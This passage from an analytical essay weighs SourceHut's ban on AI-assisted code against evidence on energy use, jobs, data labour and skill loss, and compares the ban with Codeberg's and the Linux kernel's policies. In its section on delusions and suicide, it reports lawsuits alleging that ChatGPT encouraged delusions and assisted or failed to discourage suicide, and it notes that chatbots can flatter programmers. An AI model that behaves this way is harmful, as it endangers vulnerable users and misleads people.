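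These arguments support a rule about code only if the harm is real and AI-assisted programming contributes to it.

### As much electricity as India?

SourceHut doesn't name a source for the comparison. It probably comes from BloombergNEF, an energy research firm that published a forecast on 21 July 2026, five weeks before the announcement. According to ITdaily's *AI data centers could consume a fifth of all US power*, the firm calculated that if AI kept developing at its current pace, data centres would use an additional 1,935 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2033, nearly as much as India uses. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household electricity bill.

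BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) explains where such a number comes from. The firm used a forecast of AI chip sales to estimate that the chips would need as much as 325 gigawatts of new capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033. At 68% utilization, that capacity would use 1,935 TWh a year, so the two figures almost certainly describe the same scenario. The scenario covers only AI servers and assumes that nothing else limits construction.

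BloombergNEF presents this scenario as an upper bound. The chip sales imply 207 gigawatts in the United States by 2033, but the firm's own forecast is 63 gigawatts lower because it doesn't expect the energy supply to keep up. If this is SourceHut's source, "expected" is too strong.

An older version of the comparison covers all data centres, including those that store photos and run online shops. The IMF's *AI Needs More Abundant Power Supplies to Keep Driving Economic Growth* (2025) cites a projection by OPEC, the oil exporters' group, that data centres will use 1,500 TWh of electricity by 2030, and also compares this to India's electricity use.

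India's utilities supplied 1,707 TWh in the year to March 2026, according to the Ministry of Power's *Power Sector at a Glance*. They generated more than that, 1,848 TWh, partly because power stations use some of their own output. BloombergNEF's figure of 1,935 TWh is higher than both, so the firm may have used a broader measure of consumption.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projects a much lower figure for 2030. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the consumption of all data centres at 485 TWh in 2025 and expects 950 TWh in 2030. The agency was still warning on 19 November that demand could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner estimates 565 TWh for 2026. The highest figure, for 2035,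 comes from BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), commissioned by the charity Bloomberg Philanthropies.

| Estimate | What it covers | Year | TWh | Compared with India's supply in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres | 2025 | 485 | 28% |
| Gartner, in Tom's Hardware | All data centres | 2026 | 565 | 33% |
| IEA | All data centres | 2030 | 950 | 56% |
| OPEC, in IMF | All data centres | 2030 | 1,500 | 88% |
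| BloombergNEF's chip scenario, in ITdaily | AI servers added since 2023 | 2033 | 1,935 | 113% |
| BloombergNEF | All data centres | 2035 | 2,354 | 138% |

AI accounts for only part of the IEA's 950 TWh. The agency expects AI-focused data centres to triple their consumption between 2025 and 2030. If they used x TWh in 2025 and the other data centres don't shrink, then:

3x + (485 − x) ≤ 950, so x ≤ 232.5 and 3x ≤ 697.5

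On the IEA's figures, then, AI-focused data centres would use at most about 700 TWh in 2030, or 41% of what India uses now.

India's electricity consumption is also growing. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts an increase of over 570 TWh by 2030, more than the 465 TWh that all the world's data centres would add in the same period.

Forecasts of data centres' electricity use have risen quickly, however. In its 2025 outlook, BloombergNEF expected them to use 1,200 TWh in 2035, about half its current forecast for that year. The IEA has barely changed its projection for 2030 but thinks demand could exceed expectations after that. SourceHut's comparison is a reasonable description of what the industry would like to build by the early 2030s, but a poor one of what AI uses today. Some of the planned data centres will probably never be built.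 BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest projects in the United States belong to companies that have never built a data centre.

### Clean power and new gas plants

The climate effect of electricity use depends mainly on how the electricity is generated. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, which would be only about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. That is a significant amount of pollution, but the comparison with India makes it sound larger, partly because India burns so much coal.

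SourceHut's claim about clean power is sound in principle. If a country's new wind and solar farms generate 100 TWh a year and its new data centres use 60 TWh, only 40 TWh is left to replace coal. Contracts between the data centres' owners and wind farms change this only if they paid for wind farms that nobody would otherwise have built. SourceHut doesn't say how often that happens, and it varies by company and country.

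The size of the effect also varies by region. Worldwide, data centres account for about 9% of the growth in electricity demand that the IEA expects between 2025 and 2030. In the United States they account for about half, or some 210 TWh. New American wind and solar farms can therefore replace much less existing fossil-fuel generation than they could without data centres. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) projects that data centres will use 10% of American generation in 2030 in its baseline case and 14% in its high-growth case.

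The claim about new fossil-fuel plants has better evidence. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so American developers plan to build their own gas plants on site. BloombergNEF counts 124 gigawatts of announced plants, but found target dates for only 56% of that capacity. It estimates that the plants would emit 345 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year if developers built and ran them all. The IEA expects about the same emissions from all the world's data centres in 2035.

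Most of those plants may never run. The IEA tracks the projects by satellite and found that developers had started clearing land or building at about a fifth of them. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. If emissions scale with capacity, those plants would emit roughly 40 to 75 million tonnes a year. Many developers describe the plants as temporary, but BloombergNEF worries that once a plant exists, it may be cheaper to keep running it than to switch to the grid.

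### Do households pay?

They do in some places. In PJM, the grid that serves Virginia, Pennsylvania and much of the American Midwest, wholesale electricity prices rose 76% in a year because of growing demand, ITdaily reports. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use about 34% of PJM's electricity by 2035. Household bills rise by less because they also cover wires, taxes and other charges. If wholesale power made up 40% of a bill, a 76% increase would eventually add about 30%, which is still a lot for a family on a low income.

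The IEA argues that higher prices aren't inevitable. When a data centre joins a grid with spare power plants, the plants' fixed costs can be spread over more customers, and everyone's price may fall. Prices rise when demand grows faster than supply or when regulators let the cost of new power lines fall on everyone. Regulators can also require data centres to commit money before they connect. BloombergNEF found that requests on Ohio Power's waiting list fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13 after the utility introduced special terms for very large customers. Evidently, the companies behind more than half of that demand weren't serious enough to commit money to it.

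SourceHut wrote that the average consumer "often" pays the bill. That is fair for parts of the United States, but it has much less support as a general statement about AI.

### A day with a coding agent

None of these totals show how much electricity programmers use. The IEA says that a simple text query now typically uses less electricity than running a television for the same length of time, but that agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more than simple text generation. Google measured its own service in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) and found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including the electricity for cooling and idle machines.

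One request to a coding agent can require a lot of computing. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), the programmer Simon Couch estimated that a typical day of heavy personal use of Claude Code takes about 1.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity, roughly as much as 5,400 of Google's median prompts. The estimate combines measured token counts with published outside estimates of the energy used per token, because Anthropic doesn't publish that figure.

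The other figures in this table are round numbers for comparison:

| Activity | Energy used |
|---|---|
| A laptop and screen for eight hours, at 50 watts | 0.4 kWh |
| A day of heavy coding-agent use, as Couch estimated | 1.3 kWh |
| A petrol car driving 5 km | About 3 kWh of fuel |
| An average American household for a day | About 29 kWh |

The agent uses about three times as much electricity as the programmer's own equipment, and less than half the energy of a short drive to the shops. Over 230 working days, it would use about 300 kWh, or roughly 3% of what an American household uses in a year.

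Couch's estimate dates from January, and the true figure could now be several times higher or lower. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, while people keep giving models longer and harder tasks. Someone who leaves a team of agents running all night might use ten times as much as Couch did, or 13 kWh a day, which is nearly half of an American household's consumption.

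If 30 million programmers each used 1.3 kWh a day on 230 days, together they would use about 9 TWh a year. That is enough for more than 800,000 American households, but less than 2% of what the world's data centres used in 2025. At ten times the use per person, the total would be 90 TWh, or more than 18%. SourceHut is right that AI data centres are a growing problem for the climate, even though coding with AI matters less than a programmer's drive to work.

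Electricity per user may also understate the link between AI-assisted coding and SourceHut's largest figures. The IEA points out that data centre construction depends on investors expecting a return, and programming is one of the main things people pay AI companies for. A subscription to a coding tool therefore helps to justify the next data centre, even if the subscriber's use is modest. This is the best argument for that link, but nobody has shown how much less the companies would build without the income.

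SourceHut also calls LLMs an "extremely energy-inefficient" way of writing software. On Couch's estimate, a programmer with an agent uses 1.7 kWh a day instead of 0.4, and would have to produce more than four times as much software to use less electricity per program. If one also counts a 20 km round-trip commute in a petrol car, which takes about 12 kWh, the agent would only have to raise output by about 10%. But programmers who finish sooner usually write more software rather than commute less often, so a gain in efficiency would not necessarily reduce emissions.

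### Water

SourceHut lists freshwater among the things that matter more than AI-assisted coding. Google's median prompt used 0.26 millilitres of water for cooling, or about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, Couch's day with coding agents would use about 1.4 litres, much less than a toilet flush. These figures leave out the water that power stations and chip factories use, and other companies' data centres may need more.

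Water shortages are local, so a global average can hide serious harm. A large data centre in a dry region may compete with farms and households for water, while an identical one beside a big northern river causes no difficulty. The announcement mentions no site, so its water argument is hard to assess.

### Jobs

SourceHut claims that AI is disrupting labour and widening the gap between rich and poor. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) reports on a study of American office jobs by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has gained 4.4 million jobs. The country now has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Employers mostly stopped hiring new people rather than dismissing staff. The study names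 AI as a possible cause.

AI is unlikely to have started the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and coding agents weren't yet in general use. Interest rates had risen steeply by then, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. AI may still have prolonged a decline that started for other reasons.

A better test compares workers who are more and less exposed to AI at the same employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) does this using American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers accounted for company-wide changes. Employment of software developers in that age group fell by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall.

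This comparison rules out some alternative explanations, such as a company cutting jobs of every kind because borrowing became expensive, but not causes that mainly affect junior programmers. For example, companies might have stopped hiring junior programmers because they hired too many in 2021.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, and matched the answers to official records. Chatbots had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours by the end of 2024, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. An average can hide losses among new graduates, though, and both studies mostly cover a time before coding agents could finish a day's work alone.

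The evidence that AI is causing job losses is suggestive for young workers in the United States and weak for everyone else. If AI does turn out to be responsible, AI-assisted coding contributes to this harm more directly than to climate harm, because programmers' jobs are among those at risk. But much of the work on SourceHut is done by volunteers on hobby projects, where using an LLM doesn't replace an employee.

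### Data workers

Before a company releases a model, people rate its answers, write better ones and label harmful text so that the model learns to avoid it. SourceHut says that AI companies pay people in poor countries minimum wage to do this work in inhumane conditions.

The best-known case supports much of this. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour to Make ChatGPT Less Toxic*, Billy Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of child sexual abuse, torture and suicide. Some said the work had traumatised them. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, the contractor Sama, $12.50 an hour. Kenya had no single minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52 an hour.

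Perrigo's report establishes what happened at one contractor in 2021 and 2022, but SourceHut wrote as if one description fitted the whole industry. The report can't show what data workers typically earn today, when AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers and experienced programmers far higher rates to judge models' work.

Claude and ChatGPT use the same general models for code and conversation, so people who program with them also benefit from the work that made those models safe to talk to. This is true even if, as programmers might argue, nobody needs to read about torture to train a coding tool because a computer can check whether code passes its tests. The labour objection would not apply to a coding model whose developers documented how they trained it and whom they paid.

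### Do programmers lose skill?

SourceHut says that AI makes its users worse at solving problems. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something close to this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a controlled experiment for Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, worked with an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on what they had just used.

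The group with the AI assistant scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The effect size was 0.74, so the averages differed by about three quarters of the usual spread between people's scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. With only 52 participants, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 1.3. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

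Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, the assistant almost certainly caused the lower scores. The result is also notable because a company that sells coding tools published it. But the study measured how much people learned in about an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had. An experienced programmer who has an agent write routine code in a familiar language may lose nothing important.

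Participants who had the assistant write the code scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it to explain things, or checked that they understood its code, scored 65% or more. SourceHut made a similar distinction when it prohibited AI-written code but allowed people to ask a model questions. The results give the rule some support, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

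Some evidence from medicine suggests that experts can lose a skill after they start using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Working without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign anyone at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. Programming needs a similar study that follows experienced people for a year or more.

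If DeVault is right that the hard part of programming is knowing what code to write, then judgment about design is the skill most worth protecting, and a short quiz on one library provides little evidence about it.

### Delusions and suicide

SourceHut's most serious claim about users is that chatbots have talked a growing number of people into psychosis or suicide. American states are now making similar allegations in court. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, four months after Florida did. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It replied that it has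 "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

No court has yet tested these allegations. The transcripts in such cases can still be strong evidence because they show exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone in danger, but they can't establish how often such exchanges happen or what that person would have done without the chatbot.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users at the time, that was about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. But about one in 20 American adults seriously considers suicide in any year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users would see many such conversations even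 if it harmed nobody. The figures show how many people in crisis a chatbot can help or hurt, but they don't measure how many it has made worse.

Experiments haven't settled the matter either. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, with randomly assigned voices and kinds of conversation. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more.

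The health argument doesn't seem to support a rule about code. The alleged harms come from long personal conversations in which a chatbot agrees with a frightened or deluded user. Asking an agent to fix a failing test is very different, even if the same model may be answering. Programmers aren't immune, since a chatbot can encourage one to believe that an ordinary program is a historic breakthrough. But SourceHut's rule allows private chatbot conversations of any length, while prohibiting a function pasted from one. SourceHut comes closest to addressing this harm by refusing to host chatbot software.

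### How much each argument contributes

SourceHut also says that AI helps governments deport immigrants without due process and watch poor and racialised communities, and helps people manipulate elections. SourceHut describes no cases and doesn't connect any of this to programmers' use of LLMs.

The largest potential harms SourceHut cites are mostly the ones least connected to AI-assisted coding. Loss of skill is the most closely connected, but SourceHut gives it only one sentence.

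| Argument | Is the harm shown? | Does it follow from AI-assisted coding? |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Yes, though the India figure probably comes from an upper-bound scenario | Partly: the direct share is probably small, but coding income helps pay for data centres |
| Household bills | Yes in some American regions, not in general | Weakly, for the same reasons |
| Water | Possible in dry places, but SourceHut names none | Very little on current estimates |
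| Jobs | Suggestive for young workers, with the cause unsettled | Yes, if AI is the cause, but less so for volunteer projects |
| Data workers | Yes at one contractor, not for the whole industry | Indirectly, because coding tools use the same general models |
| Loss of skill | Yes for learning a new library, not yet for experienced programmers | Yes, directly |
| Delusions and suicide | Serious individual cases, with cause and frequency unsettled | Hardly at all |
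| Surveillance, deportation and propaganda | SourceHut offers no evidence | No connection shown |

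## How does the rule compare with those of other hosts and projects?

Codeberg shares many of SourceHut's worries about AI, including energy use and exhausted maintainers, but it prohibits only projects that AI has mostly written, whereas SourceHut prohibits any AI assistance. Elsewhere, projects usually set their own rules. Some refuse all AI-assisted work, while the Linux kernel accepts it as long as a human takes responsibility for it.

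### Codeberg's vote

Members of the association behind Codeberg discuss proposals at an annual assembly and vote on them over the following 14 days. Two of the July 2026 motions concerned AI, and Codeberg reports that both passed.

Codeberg commits never to train LLMs or similar tools on its users' code or data. The published text binds only Codeberg and its own services, though Posch (2026), in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*, describes it as a ban on scraping.

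The other motion, on vibe-coded projects, was more controversial. It passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, so 71% of those who took a side were in favour. About half of the active members voted, which implies that there were roughly 1,030 and that about 35% of them voted for the ban. The vote is much better evidence of support than SourceHut's summary of a mailing list discussion, although it covers only the association's members, and people can host code on Codeberg without joining.

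*Codeberg members vote to ban AI-generated code* (Sneddon, 2026) reports that Codeberg's new terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools. The ban names Claude and OpenAI's Codex, according to *L'anti-GitHub européen dit non au code écrit par Claude et Codex* (Bada, 2026). Codeberg's announcement focuses on costs and the decline of collaboration, but *Codeberg, l'alternative à but non lucratif à GitHub* adds that Codeberg also cited the unclear copyright and licensing of AI-written code.

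### Codeberg's guidelines

"Mostly" could refer to the share of lines, files or commits. Codeberg has not chosen a measure, but it has published informal guidelines on which projects the change is likely to affect.

On Codeberg, a project is probably safe if an active community maintains it or it has a significant history from before LLMs. Maintainers who accepted LLM-generated contributions from others, knowingly or not, are also unlikely to have a problem if the project doesn't otherwise rely heavily on LLMs. Codeberg discourages small AI-written experiments and custom scripts but expects to tolerate them in practice.

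Codeberg may no longer welcome projects that agents create autonomously or that people write and maintain with heavy use of LLMs. It also has doubts about projects closely tied to the LLM ecosystem, such as LLM-written tools that make LLMs easier to use. Owners of such projects don't have to move right away, and Codeberg has ruled out a mass deletion. Its moderators will work out the details as cases arise.

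The guidelines don't quite match the terms. A 200-line script written entirely by an LLM breaks the terms as worded, but Codeberg would probably leave it alone. The terms allow a project in which AI wrote only 40% of the code, but that could still be "heavy use" under the guidelines.

The clearest public reaction since the vote came from the web browser Helium, which removed its mirrors from Codeberg in August (Sudhanshu K, 2026, *Helium drops Codeberg after the platform bans LLM projects and crypto*). Codeberg had banned cryptocurrency projects at about the same time, so AI may not have been the main reason. Helium also left by choice, so its case doesn't show how moderators would interpret "mostly".

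### Codeberg and SourceHut compared

| | Codeberg | SourceHut |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Members, by vote | Staff, after a public discussion |
| Threshold | AI wrote most of the project's code | AI assisted with any original content |
| Tickets, emails and images | The ban covers only code | Prohibited if AI helped produce them |
| Software that enables AI | Allowed by the terms, but the guidelines discourage projects closely tied to LLMs | Prohibited |
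| Existing projects | An active community or long history protects them | Old AI-assisted code may stay if future work complies |
| AI-assisted patches from outsiders | Acceptable if the project doesn't otherwise rely heavily on LLMs | Prohibited |
| Private use of AI | Outside the rule | Discouraged but allowed |
| Enforcement | Moderators judge cases, without extensive automatic scanning | Staff judge cases and rely on honesty, but suspend users who mislead them |

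A ten-year-old project with 60,000 lines of code and an active group of contributors might accept 12 AI-assisted patches this year, adding 900 lines. It would not be at risk on Codeberg, because AI would have written only about 1.5% of its code and the project has a community and a long history.

On SourceHut, the project could keep the 12 patches but would have to refuse the next one, even if it fixed only a single line. To keep accepting such patches, the maintainers would have to move the project elsewhere.

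A 300-line plugin that sends text to a chatbot passes Codeberg's test if AI wrote none of it, but SourceHut prohibits it because it enables the use of AI.

Codeberg's threshold also favours old projects over new ones that work in the same way. If a new project adds 10,000 lines a year and AI writes 60% of them, it is over the limit from the start. If the ten-year-old project did the same from now on, and nobody deleted any old code, AI-written code would not exceed half of the total for 30 years. Codeberg's moderators could still object to the project's heavy use of LLMs, but the guidelines also protect projects with a long history and don't specify which consideration takes priority.

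SourceHut would treat both projects alike.

### GitHub and other hosts

GitHub is at the other end of the range. It sells Copilot and, as Bada notes, keeps building it into more of the platform. But GitHub doesn't require projects to accept AI-assisted work, and many that ban it keep their code there. Maintainers on GitHub can therefore choose either policy, while those on SourceHut can only choose whether to be stricter than the host, for example by asking contributors not to use AI even in private.

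Flathub, an app store for Linux, also restricts AI-coded software. Sneddon reports that Flathub adopted its policy because of the burden on volunteers, who had to review large numbers of automated submissions of throwaway projects. Codeberg is more concerned about the cost of storing and testing such projects.

Discussion forums have begun to set limits too. Smith (2026) writes in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* that r/opensource, Reddit's largest open-source community, was cracking down on AI-generated projects by late October. Critics objected that the sweeping restrictions could exclude legitimate developers. A project that can't advertise on a forum loses publicity but doesn't have to move its code, bug reports or mailing lists.

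### Projects that refuse AI contributions

On 11 November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects that ban AI-generated contributions. They include Servo, a web browser engine, and Redox OS, an operating system. Some are very popular. Immich, which people use to store photos and videos on their own servers, has almost 119,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

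The true number of bans is certainly higher. Visitors suggest projects by submitting a link to a GitHub repository, and the project's policy is then checked automatically. The catalogue therefore misses projects that nobody has suggested and probably many that are hosted outside GitHub, although it includes the programming language Zig, which is on Codeberg. Some entries were also checked less recently than others. The policies of Servo and Redox OS were last verified on 12 October.

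Even so, 22 is far too few to support the claim in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed LLM contributions. Posch gives no count. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample, and many small projects probably have no written policy.

The 22 policies also differ more than the label "banned" suggests:

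| Project | What it refuses |
|---|---|
| stb, a set of C and C++ libraries | Any use of AI in a submission, including bug reports that AI has analysed |
| libvips, an image processing library | Content that AI made in whole or in part |
| QEMU, which emulates computer hardware | Contributions that maintainers believe include or derive from AI-generated content |
| pdfcpu, a set of PDF tools | Contributions that AI substantially created |
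| Meilisearch, a search engine | AI-generated content in contributions from outside |

The stb policy is stricter than SourceHut's, which allows private AI review. The pdfcpu policy is closer to Codeberg's, but it applies to each contribution rather than to the whole project. Meilisearch's policy covers only "external contributions", so its own developers are free to use AI tools.

One entry is a list of add-ons for Claude, whose maintainer prohibited AI-assisted submissions after receiving too many. That policy would satisfy half of SourceHut's rule, but the list would break the other half because it exists to help people use an LLM.

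These bans have a much narrower reach than SourceHut's. Servo's maintainers review every patch they accept and maintain the code afterwards, so they bear the consequences of their policy. A programmer who dislikes it can contribute to another project or publish a modified copy of Servo without moving any existing work. SourceHut's staff don't review users' patches, and SourceHut's rule applies to people who may never work together. It also overrides the policies of maintainers who have examined AI-assisted patches and found them useful.

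Codeberg falls in between, limiting what projects may contain while helping them enforce stricter policies of their own. Codeberg warns in its guidelines that users who send LLM contributions to a project that forbids them may not be welcome on the site.

### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's policy came from a meeting of its leading maintainers in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they agreed to require human accountability for every patch, reject purely machine-generated submissions, and ask contributors to disclose the tools they used. The written policy arrived with Linux 7.0 in 2026.

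Everyone who submits a patch to the Linux kernel must add a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The line certifies, among other things, that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's licence. The kernel's policy forbids AI agents to add the line because only a human can legally certify this.

The policy gives instructions for AI tools that look for bugs. Unless a bug is trivial, the tool must try to create a test that demonstrates it. It must then write a fix, check that it works, and disclose anything it couldn't build or test. The tool may not submit anything itself. Maintainers were spending too much time on unverified reports, and these steps move much of the checking to the person who submits them.

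When a model finds a bug, the kernel's rule is almost the reverse of SourceHut's. SourceHut allows the model to find the bug but requires a human to write the fix, whereas the kernel's instructions require the model to write it. The rationale given for the kernel's rule is that an AI tool that can find a bug can nearly always fix it, and that a fix from the same session is usually more accurate. A developer who followed the kernel's instructions would break SourceHut's terms by posting the resulting patch to a SourceHut mailing list.

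Linus Torvalds has since used an LLM on the kernel himself. In October he posted ten patches meant to relieve a bottleneck when many processors read the same file. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that Claude Code wrote the implementation and tests under his direction, and that he ran the benchmarks. An artificial test ran 23 times faster, though he expected far less improvement in real use. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of operations, and raised concerns about the patches' memory handling. Ordinary review caught these problems, but it took experienced people's time.

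The kernel also uses AI to review patches. Posch describes a review bot called Sashiko and a plan to run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that Sashiko set off the July argument in which Torvalds rejected anti-AI positions. By November, Torvalds was crediting AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

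### Why the kernel gave up its disclosure tag

The original policy asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model. Brauner (2026), in the patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, argued that this gave software companies free advertising and maintainers little or no useful information. From July, contributors only had to state in the line that an LLM had helped.

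On 8 October the Linux kernel maintainers met in Prague and decided to drop the tag for disclosing AI use altogether. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that only about 10% of the 18,533 commits examined from Linux 7.3 carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the requirement and others deliberately ignored it, so maintainers could infer almost nothing from a missing tag. In an earlier discussion on the kernel mailing list, one developer had warned that people could deny using an LLM and nobody could prove otherwise.

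Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer, disagreed with the change, arguing that clear expectations about AI were still worth having even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that rules against using tools for particular tasks were stupid, and that developers should understand what they are doing whatever tools they use. By 5 November the published policy no longer contained the requirement.

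The Linux kernel project keeps some disclosure. Its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* explains that knowing which parts came from a human and which from a tool helps make good use of reviewers' limited time. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that strongly criticises the decision, quotes a report from the Prague meeting that maintainers still want this information, but in the cover letter. The cover letter is the email that introduces a set of patches, and git doesn't store it with the code.

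Reviewers can therefore still learn how a patch was made, but someone who finds a fault five years later will have to search old emails. LPAR fears that hiding which code is AI-generated will make the kernel's copyleft licence impossible to enforce in the United States, where AI output may have no copyright protection. That seems exaggerated, because the kernel contains decades of code written before LLMs existed. The concern is more serious for a new project written mostly by AI.

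Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, has made a similar choice. Its contributors must disclose AI assistance but may not list an AI tool as a co-author or add an "assisted-by" line, according to a passage from the news site LWN.net that a developer quoted on the kernel mailing list.

The kernel's experience gives reason to doubt that SourceHut's honour system will work. Kernel contributors only had to add one line to disclose AI use, and their patches were still welcome if they did. Yet if AI had helped with 30% of those commits, two thirds of the people involved would not have disclosed it. SourceHut asks for much more, because users who admit that they intend to keep using AI have to leave. Its users may be more likely to comply, since many of them share its views and a two-week notice by email is harder to miss than a page of kernel documentation. But those who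 disagree have a stronger reason to say nothing than kernel developers did.

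## Should a code host decide how its users write software?

Unlike the kernel's maintainers, who set a policy for their own project, SourceHut's small staff set one for thousands of projects that belong to other people. A maintainer who disagrees can only leave. Someone could share all of SourceHut's worries about AI and still think each project should decide for itself.

### SourceHut's case for acting

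SourceHut argues that every organisation has politics, and says it is open about its own. On this view, a host that accepts all projects has also taken a position, because it supplies servers to people whose work may do harm. That is fair, but a host that accepts everyone doesn't force anyone to move their projects elsewhere.

SourceHut doesn't turn all its convictions into policy. DeVault said it has a policy on AI but not on Palestine because the staff are experts on software. But he concedes that many of the social and economic questions about AI are beyond their expertise, which weakens the argument. The staff can judge AI's effects on licences, maintainers and CI better than most people, but SourceHut's biggest concern is the climate, and running a code host doesn't make them experts in forecasting electricity demand.

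SourceHut could reply that people can rely on climate scientists without being scientists themselves. It would then have to explain why it couldn't likewise rely on experts on Palestine. DeVault answers that the staff have few such experts to turn to.

The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* are more cautious. The Conservancy, an American nonprofit that supports free and open-source software (FOSS), gives advice about software freedom and leaves environmental questions to other experts.

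DeVault also argues that people who control institutions can do more than individual consumers. Two people who run a code host, for example, can make a rule for thousands of programmers. He writes that shorter showers or less air conditioning might help the climate, but that these steps aren't comparable to institutional change.

SourceHut's last reason is that people who share its concerns deserve a place to work and find each other. This reason holds even if the terms have no effect on the AI industry. A programmer who wants to avoid AI-written code can ban it from their own project on any host, but if they contribute to ten other projects, they have to check ten policies. If those projects are all on SourceHut, they can assume that all ten meet the same minimum standard, at least if people are honest.

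### The cryptocurrency ban of 2022

SourceHut had excluded a category of legal software before. On 31 October 2022, DeVault gave projects related to cryptocurrency or blockchain (the shared transaction record behind most cryptocurrencies) until 1 January 2023 to leave.

He wrote that the technology had few or no legitimate uses, and that people mostly used it for "get rich quick" schemes that preyed on those in economic hardship and for crimes such as ransomware and sanctions evasion. He also objected to the energy and electronics it wasted. He argued that hosting these projects exposed new victims to scams and damaged SourceHut's reputation.

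Some of this was too sweeping. People in countries under sanctions also use cryptocurrency to buy medicine or pay for services that get around censorship. A blockchain can help auditors check that nobody has altered a log. DeVault accepted that the basic idea might be useful, but he included blockchain projects in the ban "for the time being" because most projects that advertised the technology had the same problems. Anyone who thought their project was different could ask for permission or appeal. More than three years later, the ban was still in the terms.

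There is no known public count of the projects that left, appealed or received permission. DeVault reported that SourceHut had only ever banned two people, not counting spammers and people who abused the service to mine cryptocurrency. One had harassed maintainers and ignored SourceHut's emails, and the other had used the site to advocate child sexual abuse. This suggests that the staff were slow to ban people, but the count dates from before the cryptocurrency rule took effect, so it doesn't show how they enforced that rule.

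Codeberg adopted a cryptocurrency ban in July 2026, as Posch reported, nearly four years after SourceHut did. The rule prohibits content that harms Codeberg's reputation, "such as cryptocurrency related projects". In *Codeberg to disallow Cryptocurrency projects*, a discussion on the Privacy Guides forum, one participant took this to mean that honest projects could stay. Another, who was not a fan of cryptocurrency, still called the ban a bad move.

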